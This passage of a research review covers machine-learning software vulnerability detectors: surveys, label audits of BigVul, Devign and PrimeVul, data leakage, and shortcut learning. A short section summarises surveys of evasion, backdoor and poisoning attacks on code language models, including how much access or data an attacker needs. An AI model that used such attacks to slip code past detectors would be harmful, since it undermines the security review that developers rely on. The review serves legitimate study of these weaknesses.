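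In June 2025, Shimmi, Okhravi and Rahimi published a more formal review, *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection*. They followed PRISMA, a set of guidelines for systematic reviews in which reviewers search several databases, remove duplicates, and then screen titles, abstracts and finally full texts against written criteria. This left them with 98 papers from 2018 to 2023. They complain that some earlier surveys had no written criteria, so readers can't tell what was overlooked, and that one systematic review examined only ten papers. By their account, the review by Shiri Harzevili and colleagues had meanwhile grown to 138 papers.

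Shimmi and colleagues found that graph-based models were the most common design. This reflects researchers' preferences and doesn't show that these models work best; the full graph added little to Devign's score. Shimmi and colleagues also report that 91% of the studies used AI-based methods, but that figure probably mainly reflects how they searched, since they describe the same 98 papers as focused on AI-based detection. The main limitations they name are dataset quality, reproducibility and interpretability. The opportunities they see include quantum neural networks and federated learning, which trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place, though neither would correct a wrong label.

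In their March 2025 survey, Uddin and colleagues narrowed a pool of 94 studies to 34 based on influence, which they judged by novelty, citations and later work that built on the study. The citation counts range from 127 to 1,216, with VulDeePecker the most cited. This method is sensible for a history of the field's ideas but poor for judging its results. A high reported score is one reason researchers cite a detector and compare their own with it, and a recent paper criticizing the famous detectors has had little time to collect 127 citations.

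One survey follows a detector through six phases, from building the dataset to use in real projects, and lists unsolved problems along the way. Most of the data problems it lists come up again later in this report: duplicated samples, too few vulnerable samples, synthetic programs that are simpler than real software, and a narrow range of flaw types. The survey also notes the shortage of data for languages other than C and C++. Of the 12 datasets in its overview, 11 contain C or C++ code and two contain Java.

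### How 81 papers define the task

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) studied how researchers define vulnerability detection and which datasets they test on. They searched four software engineering conferences, four security conferences and four journals for full-length papers from 2020 to 2024 that proposed or tested a machine-learning detector for software, excluding pure literature reviews and work on hardware or blockchains. The keyword search returned more than 2,500 candidates. One of the three, who had published on the topic, cut these to 109 by reading titles, and then to 81 by reading abstracts and, where necessary, full texts. A second reader would have made the selection more reliable, but they published the list, so others can check it.

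Of the 81 papers, 71 (88%) classify whole functions. Fifteen classify lines or statements, 13 classify slices that cross function boundaries, and only ten work with larger units such as files, commits or whole repositories. (The numbers add up to more than 81 because a paper can use several units.) The share of function-level papers rose every year, from 57% in 2021 to 95% in 2024. Risse and colleagues point out that people who work on static analysis and software testing have long had ways to handle the calling context, which function-level classification leaves out.

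Of the 81 papers, 39 came from software engineering conferences, 34 from journals and only eight from security conferences. Function-level papers made up a smaller share at security conferences (75%) than at software engineering conferences (92%), but the 75% is six of eight papers, so a difference of one paper would change it by about 12 points.

The dataset counts are just as lopsided. BigVul and Devign each appear in 36 papers. ReVeal, a smaller collection of about 18,000 C and C++ functions from open-source projects, appears in 22. Of the 81 papers, 53 use at least one of the three, and those 53 use nearly two on average. Testing on two datasets helps guard against the quirks of a single dataset, but it helps less against faults that the datasets share. For instance, BigVul and Devign both label vulnerable functions by the usual fixing-commit rule.

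By these counts, the trials in the previous section were typical, so a fault in function-level testing or in BigVul affects a large part of the literature, not just a few careless papers.

### Reviews of the attacks

Two surveys from late 2024 cover the separate body of research on attacks. Both deal with code language models in general, including models that write code, search it or guess who wrote it.

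In *Security of Language Models for Code*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) found 14 relevant papers among 10,267 from leading venues and used them to derive search terms. They searched six databases with 407 combinations of these terms and found 12,142 papers. They kept 60 after screening and added seven by following up references, for a total of 67 (68 in the abstract). Of these papers, 53 present attacks and 12 present defences. In this report's terms, 40 of the attack papers deal with evasion and 13 with backdoors. The topic is young, with one paper in 2018 and about ten or more a year since 2021.

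The survey's tables list the target tasks of all 53 attacks. Ten attacks, or 19%, target vulnerability detection, a share not given in the survey itself. Thirteen target authorship attribution, the task of identifying a programmer by style. Another six target "defect detection" without mentioning vulnerabilities. This is often the same task under another name; Chen and colleagues, for example, describe Devign as a dataset for defect detection. Adding all six to the ten gives 16 attacks, or 30%. However, one of the ten, DeceptPrompt, tricks code-writing models into producing flawed programs, which has little to do with fooling a detector. Only three attacks target vulnerability detection alone.

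The shortage is worst for backdoors. None of the 13 backdoor papers lists vulnerability detection as a target, and two list defect detection. Of the 12 defence papers, three list defect detection and none lists vulnerability detection. Much of what researchers know about poisoning code models therefore comes from other tasks, such as code search and code completion. The results could plausibly carry over to vulnerability detectors, which are often built on the same models, such as CodeBERT, but these counts can't confirm that.

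Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, collected 79 papers through keyword searches and references. They then selected papers by hand, including those from top venues, recent preprints and others they considered high quality. They divide the attacks into poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks, the last of which extract confidential information from a model. The survey does not give the share of papers that concern vulnerability detection. It lists bypassing a detector as one possible effect of an evasion attack, in the same entry as disguising a program's author and getting a model to write unsafe code.

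Yang and colleagues are more useful on how realistic the attacks are, because they sort them by what the attacker must know or control. Some evasion attacks require access to the model's internal parameters, while in others the attacker only has to send the model code and observe its answers. In the second group, they list 13 papers whose attacks require the model's numerical score and one whose attack requires only the verdict. A company that shows users only "flagged" or "not flagged" would block the attacks in those 13 papers, at least in their published form. Yang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a poisoning attacker to control more than 5% of the training data, and note that some published experiments went as high as 20%.

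| Survey | Years covered | Papers | How the authors chose them | Place of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiri Harzevili and colleagues, first version | 2011–2022 | 67 | Journals and conferences, 37 venues | None of five research questions |
| Shimmi and colleagues | 2018–2023 | 98 | PRISMA screening | None of four research questions |
| Uddin and colleagues | 2017–2024 | 34 | Novelty, citations and influence | None of six phases |
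| Risse and colleagues | 2020–2024 | 81 | All matching papers at 12 leading venues | Not counted |
| Chen and colleagues | 2018–August 2024 | 67 | Database search, screening and references | 53 papers on attacks, 12 on defences |
| Yang and colleagues | Up to 2024 | 79 | Database search, references and selection by hand | The whole survey |

The split between the reviews in the last column is unfortunate. Someone who wants to install a detector and reads only the reviews of detectors will learn a good deal about code graphs and class imbalance, but those reviews don't focus on what happens when the author of the code wants it to pass the detector.

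### What the reviewers agree on, and what a count can't settle

Reviewers of these detectors mostly raise the same problems. Both Shimmi and colleagues and Uddin and colleagues treat data quality as a central problem. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues consider interpretability important because a security expert who can't see why a model flagged a function has little reason to trust it. Uddin and colleagues also call for models that work across varied and unfamiliar code, and Shimmi and colleagues cite two experiments from 2022 that suggest existing detectors don't. Zhu and colleagues reran published detectors and got much lower scores than the original papers had reported. Chakraborty and colleagues found that detectors that looked promising in controlled settings often did poorly on real-world data.

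This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers read overlapping sets of papers. When several of them report that researchers worry about data quality, they may well be repeating the same few warnings. Listing problems also doesn't show how large their effects are. A reader who knows that a dataset contains duplicates still can't tell whether a detector with a reported F1 of 91% would score 88% or 30% without them.

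Counting more papers wouldn't correct for flaws in a dataset they share. In medicine, reviewers can pool many small trials because each recruited its own patients, so their chance errors tend to cancel out. But the 36 papers that use BigVul all use the same functions and labels. A shortcut that raises scores on BigVul can do so in all 36, so their average score can mislead as much as any single one. Publication probably makes this worse, since a new detector usually has to outscore earlier ones to get into a leading venue.

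Surveys mostly summarise other people's work, and they get some details wrong. Uddin and colleagues call SySeVR a function-level detector in their text but list it as slice-level in their overview of datasets. Chen and colleagues correctly describe Devign as a set of functions from four C projects, but their overview lists it as Java and links to Defects4J, a different collection. The two attack surveys also disagree about what appears to be the same poisoning experiment by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. Chen and colleagues say that it succeeded with 1% of the training data poisoned, while Yang and colleagues criticise it for poisoning 5% to 20%. None of these slips changes a conclusion.

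Readers can check a reported score only by going back to the data or running the detector again. Risse and colleagues inspected 100 BigVul functions labelled vulnerable and confirmed a vulnerability in 39. Uddin and colleagues describe the CVE identifiers, summaries and code changes in BigVul as "meticulously curated".

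## Audits of the data the detectors learn from

Many of the labels that detectors train on are wrong, mainly because dataset builders assume that a fixing commit changes only vulnerable functions. Several teams have checked samples of these labels by hand, and in 2026 an agent checked three whole datasets by running the code. Estimates of the share of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels that are wrong range from 43% to 75%. Correcting the labels lowers the detectors' scores considerably, but it doesn't settle whether a single function contains enough information to be labelled.

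### How a fixing commit becomes a label

The usual rule is that when a commit fixes a security flaw, the old version of every function it changed counts as vulnerable. BigVul's builders found such commits through links in a database of CVEs, and counted all other functions in the changed files as harmless. Devign's builders searched commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to their changes, for security-related words and then sorted the results by hand. Nobody has to read each function, so the method can label hundreds of thousands of them with little work.

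Labelling every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable can mislabel functions when the commit does more than repair the flaw. *VulValidate* gives an example from zstd, a compression library from Facebook. The commit that repaired CVE-2019-11922, a flaw that lets an attacker write past the end of an output buffer, altered the behaviour of one function and only added log messages to three others. BigVul labels all four functions as vulnerable.

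Risse and colleagues found that the most common cause of wrong labels in BigVul (48%) and in DiverseVul (66%), a 2023 collection with 18,945 vulnerable functions, was that programmers had to adapt a function to a repair elsewhere. For instance, if the repair of `save_name` had added a length parameter to `store`, every function that calls `store` would have changed too, and the usual rule would label them all vulnerable. Other mislabeled functions had changed for unrelated reasons, such as a new comment or different spacing.

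In Devign the most common cause of wrong labels (54%) was that the commit hadn't fixed a security flaw at all. Keyword searches are prone to this error. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) found it in D2A, whose builders combined a keyword search with warnings from a static analyser. Some commits that mentioned "memory", for example, did not repair unsafe memory operations.

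Some samples leave out the code that contains the flaw. One BigVul entry has only 23 of the original function's 129 lines, and the faulty memory access is in the missing part.

Researchers have checked the "harmless" labels less than the "vulnerable" ones. Croft and colleagues found a few functions that appear in BigVul under both labels, because a commit changed the same file without touching the flawed function, and someone reported the flaw only later. These contradictions affect 0.1% of BigVul's functions, but they reveal only the hidden flaws that someone later noticed. In an earlier study of a different dataset, Croft and colleagues counted at least twice as many hidden flaws as known ones. The audits below checked only functions labelled vulnerable, so they don't measure the error rate of the "harmless" labels.

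### What human readers found

Croft and colleagues randomly drew 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets. Two of them read the commit message, any vulnerability report, the changed lines and the whole function, then settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 80% of the labels correct in Devign, 54% in BigVul and 29% in D2A. They found no errors in Juliet, as expected of test programs written to contain a given flaw.

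In an audit by Ding and colleagues, three readers checked 50 functions per dataset and decided by majority vote whether each label was correct. They judged only 24% of the labels correct in CodeXGLUE, a widely used release of the Devign data. For BigVul and DiverseVul, Ding and colleagues reused figures of 25% and 60% from an earlier audit by DiverseVul's creators. The creators had a reason to find their own dataset cleaner than BigVul, but Risse and colleagues, who had no stake in DiverseVul, judged more of its labels correct (65%).

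Sampling error can't explain the gap between 80% and 24% for Devign, since it accounts for roughly ten points either way in samples of this size. The two teams applied different rules. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed lines were related to the reported problem, but did not check whether anyone could exploit it, and they counted unclear cases as correct. Ding and colleagues accepted a label only if the commit repaired a security flaw and the labeled function contained that flaw. They rejected the label if the flaw was spread over several functions.

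The audit by Risse and colleagues accepted 47% of Devign's labels, 33 percentage points fewer than the audit by Croft and colleagues. Both teams published the causes of the errors they found, which helps to show where they disagree. Risse and colleagues rejected 27% of the Devign functions because the commit had not fixed a security flaw, whereas Croft and colleagues rejected only 7% for that reason. This difference accounts for 20 of the 33 points. Another ten come from functions that had changed for structural or unrelated reasons, and three from functions that Risse and colleagues could not decide. The auditors therefore disagree mostly about which repairs count as security repairs. Their samples came from projects such as FFmpeg and QEMU, where a programmer may well fix a memory error without saying whether anyone could exploit it.

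Croft's team checked only functions labelled vulnerable, so Risse and colleagues are wrong to suggest that Croft's figure is higher partly because it includes harmless functions, whose labels are more often right. The stricter audits are the better guide for judging a tool that claims to find security flaws, but a developer who wants to hear about any bug could reasonably prefer the lenient one.

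Wrong labels also affect what a detector learns. Croft and colleagues trained LineVul on each dataset and tested it on the functions they had checked by hand. All of these were originally labelled "vulnerable", so every alarm counted as correct under the original labels. With the corrected labels, precision fell by 29% for Devign, 50% for BigVul and 80% for D2A. In the samples, 20%, 46% and 71% of the labels were wrong, so LineVul flagged wrongly labelled functions at least as readily as correctly labelled ones. It had apparently learned to recognise the functions that the labelling method picks out, which are often those that somebody edited during a repair.

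### Checking labels by running the code

Reading 300 functions took Risse and colleagues more than 150 hours, so manual audits stay small. *VulValidate* (published in October 2026) reports an audit of all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, which Ding and colleagues built. Claude Opus 5, running as an agent with access to a command line and testing tools, audited each function in about 20 minutes. The whole audit cost about $60,000, or $1.70 per function.

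For each function, the agent first recovers the project's code from just before and just after the fixing commit. It uses the code change and the CVE entry to work out what might be wrong, then writes an input that should trigger the fault. It runs the old version with tools that report faults such as writes outside a buffer, and adjusts the input until a fault appears or it has to stop. If it finds a fault, it runs the same input on the repaired version. It confirms the label only if it can trace the fault to the labelled function.

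To reject a label, the agent must show, among other things, that the function and its disputed lines ran and that the tools could have caught the suspected fault. It must also give a reason, based on the source code, why the function isn't to blame. Without that evidence, the function stays undecided even if the agent searched for the fault and didn't find it.

In the zstd case, the agent gave the library a 192-byte output buffer, which was too small. In the old version, `ZSTD_buildCTable` wrote one byte past the end of the buffer, while the repaired version returned an error. The other three functions ran with no fault in their own code, so the agent rejected their labels.

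| Dataset | Croft and colleagues accepted | Ding and colleagues accepted | Risse and colleagues accepted | *VulValidate* confirmed | *VulValidate* rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | 24% | 47% | – | – |
| BigVul | 54% | 25% (earlier audit) | 39% | 40% | 43% |
| DiverseVul | – | 60% (earlier audit) | 65% | 56% | 11% |
| PrimeVul | – | 86% and 92% (two labelling rules) | – | 92% | 1% |

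The last two columns leave out functions that the agent couldn't decide on or couldn't run. These functions make up a third of DiverseVul, so the true share of wrong labels in that dataset could be anywhere from a tenth to over two fifths.

Two members of the audit team reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions without seeing its answers, and upheld at least 90% in every group. They had helped to write the criteria, so a comparison with outsiders is more informative. On 92 BigVul functions judged by both the agent and Risse and colleagues, their decisions matched in 77% of cases, the same rate at which Risse's and Croft's teams agreed with each other. In 17 of the 21 disagreements, the agent had confirmed a function that Risse and colleagues considered secure. The agent confirms a function if it contains any real fault, even if the CVE describes another one, the commit doesn't repair it, or no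 attacker can reach it, so "confirmed" is a weaker claim than "vulnerable" in the usual sense.

The detectors scored much lower against the corrected labels. On the original BigVul labels, LineVul had an F1 of 85.5% and a precision of 91%. Against the corrected labels, the same trained model had an F1 of 59.4% and a precision of 47%. Training on corrected labels raised the F1 to 66.5%, but this doesn't show that LineVul became better at finding flaws. On a test without the functions whose labels the agent had rejected, the retrained LineVul scored lower than the original one (71.5% compared with 78.5%). Three of the other four detectors also did worse after retraining in this comparison, though each result comes from a single training run.

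### Copied functions and knowledge of the future

Programmers copy a lot of code, and many datasets include several versions of the same project. A detector can therefore get a test function right by memorising a copy of it in the training set.

Ding and colleagues compared every vulnerable test function with the training functions, ignoring differences in spacing. They found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul had exact copies in the training data, as did 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in CodeXGLUE. The highest share, 18.9%, was in CVEfixes, a collection of vulnerability-fixing commits in many programming languages.

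Croft and colleagues used a broader definition of a copy, which includes functions that differ in a few statements but have the same label. By this definition, 10% of Devign's functions have a copy somewhere in the dataset, as do 17% of BigVul's, 84% of Juliet's and 98% of D2A's. They then removed test functions that had a copy in the training set and measured LineVul's Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. On D2A, the coefficient fell from 0.77 to 0.14, and recall fell from 63% to 5%. The coefficient fell by 14% on Devign and 10% on Juliet. It didn't change on BigVul, so copies probably don't explain the high scores there.

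Random splits cause a related problem, which Ding and colleagues call time travel. If a programmer repairs the same mistake in `save_name` and a similar function, `save_address`, in one commit, a random split can put one function in the training set and the other in the test set. It can even put the repaired `save_name` in the training set and the flawed version in the test set. A detector in use never has this advantage, because the flaws it should find haven't been repaired yet.

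Ding and colleagues sorted the PrimeVul samples by commit date. They used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, and kept all functions from one commit together. This doesn't rule out every leak, since the text used to pre-train a language model may already include the test projects.

### Old detectors on better data

In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020), Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues tested four well-known detectors on code that the detectors' designers had not chosen. The detectors were VulDeePecker, SySeVR, Russell's convolutional network and Devign, which the team had to rebuild because its code wasn't public. For the tests, they built the ReVeal dataset from security patches for Chromium and the Debian version of the Linux kernel. It has 18,169 functions, 9% of them vulnerable.

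On real-world data, models trained on the older datasets performed about 73% worse on average than their designers reported. After retraining on real-world data, they were still about 54% worse. VulDeePecker's precision, for instance, fell from 86.9% to 11.1%, and retraining raised it only to 17.7%.

Some of this drop occurred because vulnerable samples were rarer, which lowers precision. About 30% of VulDeePecker's original samples were vulnerable. Reducing that share to 9% would have lowered its precision to about 60%, even with the same recall and false-positive rate. The rest of the drop reflects worse detection. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the poor results to duplicated and unbalanced training data, models that miss dependencies between parts of the code, and features unrelated to the flaws. They found that duplicates accounted for up to 68% of the data behind some earlier detectors.

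The ReVeal dataset contains real code and a more realistic proportion of flawed code, but its labels follow the usual rule. Risse and colleagues also wanted to audit ReVeal but couldn't, because the published data doesn't identify the commits the code came from.

PrimeVul attacks the labels directly. Ding and colleagues merged the security-related commits from BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, and left out Devign because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security. They removed functions that were identical apart from spacing. They then labelled a function vulnerable only if it met one of two conditions:

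- It was the only function that the commit changed.
- The NVD's description of the flaw mentions the function by name, or mentions its file and the commit changed no other function there.

PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions from 755 projects. *VulValidate*'s high confirmation rate for PrimeVul suggests that these strict rules work, but they favour flaws with small, localised repairs. The first condition would exclude the zstd commit, for example, because it touched four functions. Flaws that require changes throughout a program may be harder to detect, and PrimeVul has fewer of them.

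Ding and colleagues trained five code language models on BigVul and on PrimeVul. The largest two had 7 billion parameters, and one of these was StarCoder2:

| StarCoder2 | F1 | Flaws missed at a false-positive rate of at most 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on BigVul | 68.26% | 69.14% |
| Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | 3.09% | 96.83% |
| Trained and tested on PrimeVul | 18.05% | 89.64% |

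StarCoder2 flagged almost nothing in PrimeVul's test set, and its F1 of 3.09% was lower than the 5.2% that a detector would get by flagging everything. Training on PrimeVul raised the F1 of all five models, but none exceeded 21.5%, and the model with 60 million parameters (19.7%) did slightly better than StarCoder2.

The last column uses Ding and colleagues' limit of 126 false alarms on PrimeVul's test set, so it doesn't depend on the threshold the designers chose. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 misses 623 of the 695 flaws and finds 72. Its list has about 198 entries, 36% of which are real flaws.

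Ding and colleagues call CodeBERT "actually useless in practice" because it missed most of BigVul's flaws under this limit. That seems too harsh. A random selection of 198 functions from PrimeVul's test set would include about five of the 695 flaws, so StarCoder2's list of the same length is about 14 times better than chance. An auditor with a few days could use it, but it isn't evidence that a program is safe, since it omits nine out of ten known flaws.

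The drop from 68% to 18% has several causes, because PrimeVul differs from BigVul in its labels, its split, its copies and its share of vulnerable functions. The smaller share of vulnerable functions explains only part of the drop. With roughly the same recall and false-positive rate as on BigVul, StarCoder2's F1 would have fallen to about 57%. Copies probably matter little, because removing them from BigVul's test set made no difference to LineVul. The rest of the drop is probably due mainly to the labels and the split by date, but the experiment can't separate their effects. Ding and colleagues also gave vulnerable functions more weight during training, which raised one model's F1 slightly, but that model still missed about 90% of the flaws at the 0.5% limit.

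### Whether one function holds enough information

Results on Juliet suggest that better labels, the remedy so far for bad ones, won't always solve the problem. Juliet's labels are correct by construction, yet a quarter of its functions are identical to another function with the opposite label. Croft and colleagues found that these include helper functions that write to a buffer without a check. The missing check does harm only if the rest of the test program passes in certain values, so the same helper appears in both flawed and harmless programs. Without the contradictory functions, LineVul's correlation score on Juliet rose from 0.91 to 0.999, which means that nearly all its remaining errors there had come from functions with no single correct label.

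Risse and colleagues looked for the same problem in real code. They judged that 151 of the 300 functions they read were actually vulnerable, and that none of the 151 flaws could be established from the function alone. If the two readers judged correctly, flaws that can be established this way probably make up no more than about 2% of the vulnerable functions in these datasets.

About half of the flaws depend on what another function does or returns, and most of the rest depend on the arguments that callers pass in. A few depend on type declarations, global settings or the machine that runs the program. One of their examples comes from TensorFlow Lite, a library that runs machine-learning models on phones and other small devices. The function divides an array into equal parts. In simplified form it looks like this:

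```c
int split_evenly(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    if (input_size % num_splits != 0) return ERROR;
    int slice_size = input_size / num_splits;
    return resize_parts(slice_size);
}
```

The second line is a safety check that computes the remainder of a division to make sure the parts come out even. But if `num_splits` is zero, the check itself divides by zero and the program crashes. Whether that can happen depends on the callers. If every caller in a program rejects zero before calling the function, no input can cause the crash, and the right label is "harmless". But the right label is "vulnerable" in a program that reads the number from a file a stranger can supply, because the stranger can write a zero into it. As with `save_name`, a function-level detector must give the same answer for both programs, so it is wrong about one of them however well it has learned.

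Risse and colleagues also took 90 functions labelled secure, 30 from each dataset, and tried to invent a reasonable program in which each would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. For example, `HTTP_Clone`, a function from the web cache Varnish, has no known vulnerability, but it crashes the program if a caller gives it a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. Risse and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot soundly evaluate detectors on single functions.

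That conclusion depends on a strict definition. Very many C functions crash when they receive a null pointer, and programmers often leave it to the caller to avoid this, so the 82 functions reflect how C is written as much as how detectors work. A prediction made without context can still be useful. The unrepaired `save_name` counts as context-dependent because every caller might cut names to 15 characters, but a careful reviewer would want the check added anyway. A detector could also learn that functions with an unchecked copy are vulnerable more often than others, which would help reviewers decide what to inspect first. However, the finding does mean that a verdict on a function alone cannot be treated as a statement about a particular program.

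*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested four smaller commercial language models on vulnerable functions in C, C++ and Python, shown either alone or with the functions that they call or that call them. The extra code did not consistently improve detection. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about 98% of the functions either way, while GPT-4.1 Mini fell from 74% to 54% when it also received the called functions.

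This looks like evidence against the need for context, but the test contained no harmless functions, and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Context should help most in clearing functions that only look dangerous, which this test couldn't measure. A different result of the same study is more telling. When Lira and colleagues checked the explanations for a sample of functions shown alone, Haiku had correctly identified and explained the flaw in 93.6% of cases. Apparently one can often see from a function what could go wrong in it, even if one can't tell whether it ever does. (The flaws were public, so some of the explanations may come from the model's training text.)

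It can also be unclear which function is vulnerable. Lira and colleagues describe a flaw in libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. One function can report success but return a null pointer, which its caller uses without checking. Changing either function would prevent the crash. In such cases, Risse and colleagues labeled only the called function as vulnerable. A different convention would have changed some of their labels, but it would hardly have made the flaws visible from one function alone.

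Their readers were two of the paper's three authors, who had expected to find this dependence. They agreed on 98% of the context judgements, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two people who call nearly everything context-dependent will nearly always agree. They published all labels and explanations, so sceptics can check individual cases.

The datasets also contain mostly C code. In languages that manage memory automatically, other mistakes are more common, such as building a database query from unchecked input. Whether an attacker can exploit these mistakes also depends on where the input comes from, so the finding probably applies to those languages too, but Risse and colleagues didn't test this.

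In *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models*, Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and Dahlén (2024) trained detectors for JavaScript, Java, Python, PHP and Go on data from CVEfixes. They removed duplicates and split the data by date. F1 ranged from 24% to 70%, with the best results for JavaScript. However, 47% of the JavaScript samples were vulnerable, so flagging every sample as vulnerable would give an F1 of about 64%. Al Atiiq and colleagues also used the CVEfixes labels unchanged, though the earlier audit that Ding and colleagues cite judged only 52% of them correct. The results therefore can't show whether single functions hold more information in these languages than in C.

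### What to ask of a detector instead

The simplest of the solutions that Risse and colleagues discuss is to let a detector abstain when a function doesn't contain enough information to tell whether it is vulnerable. By their own figures, however, a detector that followed this rule would abstain almost every time.

A detector could receive more of the program than a single function. BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul record the commit each function came from, so researchers can recover the whole project around it, and repository-level benchmarks for agents now test detection with the whole project available. Slices across functions can also supply the missing code, but someone must first choose the statement to start from, which is already part of finding the flaw. A detector may also not use the context it is given. Risse and colleagues got close to the best published scores on BigVul and Devign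 with a classifier given only word counts, so a network could keep scoring well on these datasets while ignoring everything outside the function.

Their most demanding proposal is that a detector should prove each flaw it reports with a test that triggers it. For the array-splitting function, this would be a file that makes the real program divide by zero. Such a test settles whether the function's callers can pass it a zero, without relying on anyone's label. This was a suggestion for future work in 2024. The agent in *VulValidate* has since triggered faults in more than half of the functions it examined, although it had access to the repair, which showed it where to look. It also ran some functions outside their original program, which can't show that an attacker could reach them.

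A triggering test proves that a flaw exists, but when a detector fails to produce one, the function may be harmless or the detector may have tried the wrong inputs. A benchmark built on such tests can therefore count the flaws a detector finds much more reliably than it can establish that the remaining code is safe.

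## Tests of which features the networks rely on

Researchers have often found that trained detectors react to something other than the flaw. A linear classifier given only short runs of tokens beat VulDeePecker on its own data. On BigVul, a classifier given only word counts came within ten points of the best published detector. When one team removed the flaws from its test programs, five detectors kept their original answer in about 84% of cases. All these tests used trained classifiers, so the results don't carry over to large language models or agents.

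### Why a held-out test misses shortcuts

A network can do well on a held-out test by relying on shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the label but have nothing to do with the flaw. Suppose a dataset takes 80% of its vulnerable functions and 10% of its harmless ones from a single project, whose programmers start every function name with `px_`. The rule "flag every function that contains `px_`" then has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% on the training set. A random split puts the project's functions into the training and test sets in about the same proportions, so the rule does about as well on the test set, even though it would flag nothing in programs that don't use the prefix. A larger test set would only measure these rates more precisely.

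A held-out test reveals whether a network has only memorised its training functions, but it doesn't reveal reliance on a shortcut that also works on new samples from the same dataset. To find such shortcuts, researchers have to restrict the classifier's input, change the code, or estimate how much each token contributed to an answer.

### Array sizes and brackets in VulDeePecker's data

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for shortcuts in the dataset published with VulDeePecker. They took 39,757 slices about buffer errors, 26% of them labelled vulnerable, and read a random sample by hand. Some array sizes seemed to occur in only one class, so they counted the sizes across the dataset.

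| Array size | Occurrences | Share in harmless slices |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 116 | 99.1% |
| 1,024 | 100 | 96.0% |
| 128 | 26 | 92.3% |
| 3 | 70 | 75.7% |
| 100 | 6,364 | 67.8% |

Because 74% of all slices are harmless, only the top three array sizes help a classifier much. Slices with an array of 32 characters are almost always labeled "harmless", although that size doesn't make code safe. However, these three sizes occur only 242 times in nearly 40,000 slices, so they can't explain much of a detector's score.

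The network probably had no information about buffer sizes. Arp and colleagues' version of VulDeePecker replaces numbers with placeholders such as `INT1`, which removes the difference between `char name[16]` and `char name[32]`. Because of this and the 50-token limit, the text of some slices no longer determines the right label. If the network labels such a slice correctly, it must be relying on some other feature or be right by chance.

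To find out what it uses, Arp and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the network's output and passes it back through the layers, so that each unit hands its relevance down to the units that contributed to it. In its simplest form the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the layer below, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. At the bottom, every token has a relevance score.

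Arp and colleagues took the ten most relevant tokens of each slice. `INT1` was among them in 70.8% of slices, an opening bracket in 61.1% and an asterisk in 47.2%. They conclude that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of such artefacts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because brackets are very common in C. If five of a slice's 50 tokens are opening brackets, ten tokens chosen at random will include at least one 69% of the time.

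Arp and colleagues compared VulDeePecker with a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that counts every run of three tokens and adds up a weight for each. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, the linear classifier found 96.3% of the vulnerable slices, while VulDeePecker found 81.8% with 18 times as many parameters. The linear classifier can add up the evidence from an array's declaration and a copy several lines later, but it can't relate the two. Apparently, a classifier gains little on this dataset by doing more than that. Arp and colleagues think VulDeePecker probably also just combines special tokens, but the comparison doesn't settle this, because two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways.

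### The same mistakes in other security research

Shortcuts are one of ten pitfalls that Arp and colleagues looked for in 30 papers from four leading security conferences. Only four of the papers were about vulnerability discovery. The others covered subjects such as malware, network attacks and online scams. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped to settle disagreements. A later version of the study, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, gives the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present:

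| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would be unavailable in practice | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | The researchers test only in the laboratory and do not discuss the practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The score ignores the needs of the application, such as few false alarms | 33% |
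| Spurious correlations | The model learns shortcuts | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The comparison leaves out simpler or established methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The researchers ignore attacks on the model itself | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | The labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Biased parameter selection | The final settings depend on the test set | 10% |
| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks or flaws are | 10% |

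Sampling bias affects at least partly 90% of the 30 papers, and data snooping 73%. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. The papers weren't a random sample. Of the 135 authors the team contacted, 49 replied, and all of them agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall.

The 20% figure for shortcuts is probably too low. Reviewers counted a pitfall only if they could see it in the paper or its data and code, and they often couldn't tell whether a model relied on shortcuts when the researchers hadn't tried to explain its decisions. Audits of vulnerability datasets suggest that the 10% figure for wrong labels is also too low.

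Arp and colleagues trained an Android malware classifier on the features used by a detector called Drebin. The harmless apps came from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores. The classifier detected 96.4% of the malware, but only 84.6% when the malicious apps also came from Google Play. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address `play.google.com`, so it had partly learned which store an app came from, a shortcut introduced by the choice of data sources.

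### A classifier that only counts words

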